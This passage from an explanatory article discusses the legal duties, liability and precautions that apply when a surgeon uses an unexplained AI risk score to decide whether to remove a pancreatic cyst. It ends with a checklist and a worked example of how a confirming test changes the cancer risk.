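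European data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that people subject to such decisions can demand an intelligible account of how the system used their data. Blackman and Veerapen conclude that European fundamental rights rule out a black box that decides by itself, but not one that a clinician consults. A surgeon who considers the score together with the scan and the patient's wishes is consulting the system, but a clinic that operated on everyone above a threshold might be letting it decide.

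### What to tell the patient

Under British consent law, what a doctor must tell a patient depends largely on what the patient would want to know. In Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about the material risks of a treatment and about reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. In McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board (2023), the same court held that doctors use professional judgement to decide which alternatives are reasonable.

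Neither case involved AI. Whatever part the model played, the surgeon has to discuss the dangers of a resection and, if it is reasonable, the alternative of watching the cyst. Whether the surgeon must also mention the model is debatable. The case for mentioning it is strongest when the score changes the surgeon's recommendation, since most patients would want to know that the main reason for removing part of their pancreas was a calculation that did not include the scan. If the surgeon would have recommended the operation from the scan alone, the model matters less to the patient's choice.

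Consent law in the United States varies by state. Some states use a patient-based standard, similar to the British one, that a federal appeals court set out in Canterbury v. Spence in 1972. Others require doctors to disclose only what a reasonable doctor would, so a surgeon there could probably not mention AI for as long as most surgeons don't. Since September 2025, Texas law has required practitioners to tell a patient if they use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment from the patient's record.

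Patients may also misunderstand what kind of evidence the model provides. In *Patients' Views on AI for Risk Prediction in Shared Decision-Making*, an interview study with people considering knee replacement, some saw the AI as a second opinion, and one theme was "Ultimately I trust the surgeon". A score that partly reflects the referral isn't an independent opinion, and a patient who trusts the surgeon will assume the surgeon has checked it. The surgeon could tell the 64-year-old that a computer model used old records, that it suggests a cancer risk of about one in six, that the true figure could be closer to one in two, and that a further test would narrow this down.

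### Liability and professional guidance

If the surgeon removes a harmless cyst, or leaves one that proves to be cancer, a court would ask whether the decision was reasonable when the surgeon made it. Under English law, doctors are generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what they did and that opinion stands up to logical analysis. American courts also compare a doctor's conduct with what a competent colleague would have done. A model's recommendation has no special status under either approach, and can't excuse a bad operation or oblige a surgeon to operate.

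Scholars disagree about how much opacity adds to the legal risk. Some whom Blackman and Veerapen quote fear that a doctor who followed an unexplained output could not show in court that doing so was reasonable, and that the patient's injury would look like proof that it wasn't. Others reply that doctors answer for how they acted and don't need to know how a device works inside. Blackman and Veerapen agree with the second group and point out that good decisions can have bad outcomes. Both views give the surgeon an incentive to have grounds for operating that don't depend on the score.

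If a surgeon rejects a score of 0.92 and the patient turns out to have cancer, the decision could easily be presented as negligence. An unnecessary resection is easier to defend as caution, so surgeons might follow a high score to protect themselves even if the operation is more likely to harm the patient. One author quoted in the review thinks that a doctor who follows a wrong prediction breaches the standard of care only if the reasons for rejecting it were obvious enough to a professional. For a cyst, a thin wall and a normal duct might be such reasons, and a surgeon who relied on them should record them.

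Responsibility may also fall on the hospital or the developer, and Singh and colleagues find that existing legal frameworks offer limited guidance on how to divide it. The EU has partly addressed this with a directive that treats software as a product and will apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for an injured patient to prove a defect, a court can presume one. Developers may therefore find unexplained models harder to defend.

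Professional bodies expect doctors to answer for decisions they make with AI. The General Medical Council, which licenses doctors in the UK, takes this position and also asks them in its consent guidance to be open about uncertainty. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents American licensing authorities, wrote in 2024 that doctors who follow an AI's recommendation should be able to give their own rationale, and that acting without one may fall short of the standard of care even if the patient does well. It also said that doctors who depart from the advice should document why. Since 2025, the American Medical Association has called for developers to ensure that clinical AI tools provide explanations doctors can interpret and act on. These positions aren't law, but a licensing board or a court may take them into account. Under the Federation's standard, a surgeon may use the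 cyst model but should have their own rationale for a resection.

### What to have in hand

The following list combines legal duties, what the evidence supports, and judgement about what is prudent before an irreversible operation. No regulator or professional body has issued it.

1. An intended use that matches the patient. The developers should state whom the model is for, what outcome it predicts and over what period. The FDA recommends this information, and the AI Act will require much of it in the EU. The evidence also supports it, since models can fail on patients unlike those in their training data. Rudin told Quanta Magazine (2023) that in healthcare one needs to know whether a model even applies to the patient.

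2. Local validation and calibration. The hospital needs results from its own patients, or very similar ones, at the threshold it will use. This requirement rests on evidence, above all the varying results of the sepsis models. Few developers can meet it at present. Only 10 of 60 studies of AI for strokes and other disorders of the brain's blood vessels reported external validation, according to a review that Singh and colleagues cite. How many local cases are enough is a matter of judgement.

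3. Checked inputs. Someone should compare the record with the patient. Rudin gives the example of an American score for the risk of reoffending that requires staff to enter 137 factors by hand. With an error rate of 1% per factor, there is a 75% chance of at least one mistake, and a man was denied parole because of a miscalculated score. The need for checking follows from that arithmetic, and the AI Act will also make hospitals responsible for the relevance of inputs they control.

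4. The surgeon's own prior judgement. The surgeon should study the scan and write down an estimate before seeing the score. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* recommends consulting the model only after an initial decision, as a writer uses a spelling checker. Experiments on whether doctors should go first have had mixed results, so this is mainly a judgement. It does at least preserve an opinion that the model can't have influenced.

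5. A confirming test that is independent of the model. It should measure something the model didn't use, such as the contents of the cyst. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* likewise permits unexplained advice if the doctor can confirm it independently. Evidence shows how accurate a given test is, but the decision to insist on one before surgery is a judgement.

6. A second opinion if the surgeon and the model disagree. The colleague should see the scan before learning the score or the surgeon's view. The experiments on automation bias support that precaution, and the rest is judgement.

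7. The patient's informed choice. The law requires the surgeon to discuss the risks of the operation and the reasonable alternatives. Disclosing the model's role is a legal duty in Texas and, in many other places, mostly a matter of judgement for now.

8. A record of the reasons. It should include the model's version and score, the surgeon's prior estimate, the test results, what the patient heard and why the surgeon followed or rejected the advice. This rests mainly on professional guidance, though the record would also be important evidence in court. It also lets the hospital check later how the model's advice turned out.

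A surgeon doesn't need all of this to order another scan. The requirements should become stricter as the next action becomes harder to reverse, though the exact steps in this table are a matter of judgement.

| What the score might prompt | What the surgeon should have first |
|---|---|
| An earlier repeat scan | A matching intended use, checked inputs and the patient's agreement |
| A sample from the cyst, taken through an endoscope | Local validation and a prior judgement as well |
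| Removal of part of the pancreas | Everything on the list |

In an emergency there may be no time for a confirming test or a second opinion. The surgeon should then give the model less weight and rely on established practice.

### The list applied to the cyst

The 64-year-old's surgeon has very little of the evidence a resection would require. The developers tested the model on patients who had their cysts surgically removed, so its intended use may not include cysts found by chance. There is no local calibration, and the surgeon's own correction gives a risk of either 17% or 45%, depending on how the referral code affected the original test. Someone also needs to confirm that the codes in the record are correct.

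The cyst causes no symptoms, so there is time to look at it more closely. A doctor could pass an endoscope with an ultrasound probe into the patient's stomach, examine the cyst and draw off some fluid. This carries a small risk of bleeding, infection or inflammation of the pancreas, but is far safer than a resection. Suppose, as an invented example, that the test is positive in 80% of patients with cancer and 10% of those without it. A positive result then multiplies the odds of cancer by 8, and a negative one by about 0.22.

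| Risk before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 62% | 4% |
| 45% | 87% | 15% |

Whichever starting risk is correct, a positive result puts the patient's risk above both treatment thresholds calculated earlier (25% and 50%), and a negative result puts it below both. With either threshold, the test would settle whether the risk justifies a resection, and the surgeon would no longer have to work out what the referral code means. At a hospital with a threshold of 10%, a negative result would settle this only if the lower starting risk were correct. The calculation assumes that the test's errors are unrelated to the codes in the patient's record. The test's real accuracy also depends on who performs it, so the surgeon should ask for the hospital's own figures.

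If the surgeon considers the cyst harmless after studying the scan but the test is positive, a colleague should review the case before anyone schedules an operation. The patient may reasonably decline surgery at a 62% risk of cancer, or want it at 15%, because people differ in how they weigh a possible cancer against the certainty of an operation. For now, the surgeon can record that the model gave a score of 0.92 without reasons, that this corresponds to a risk of roughly 17% to 45% at this clinic, and that the patient has agreed to an ultrasound before deciding about surgery.
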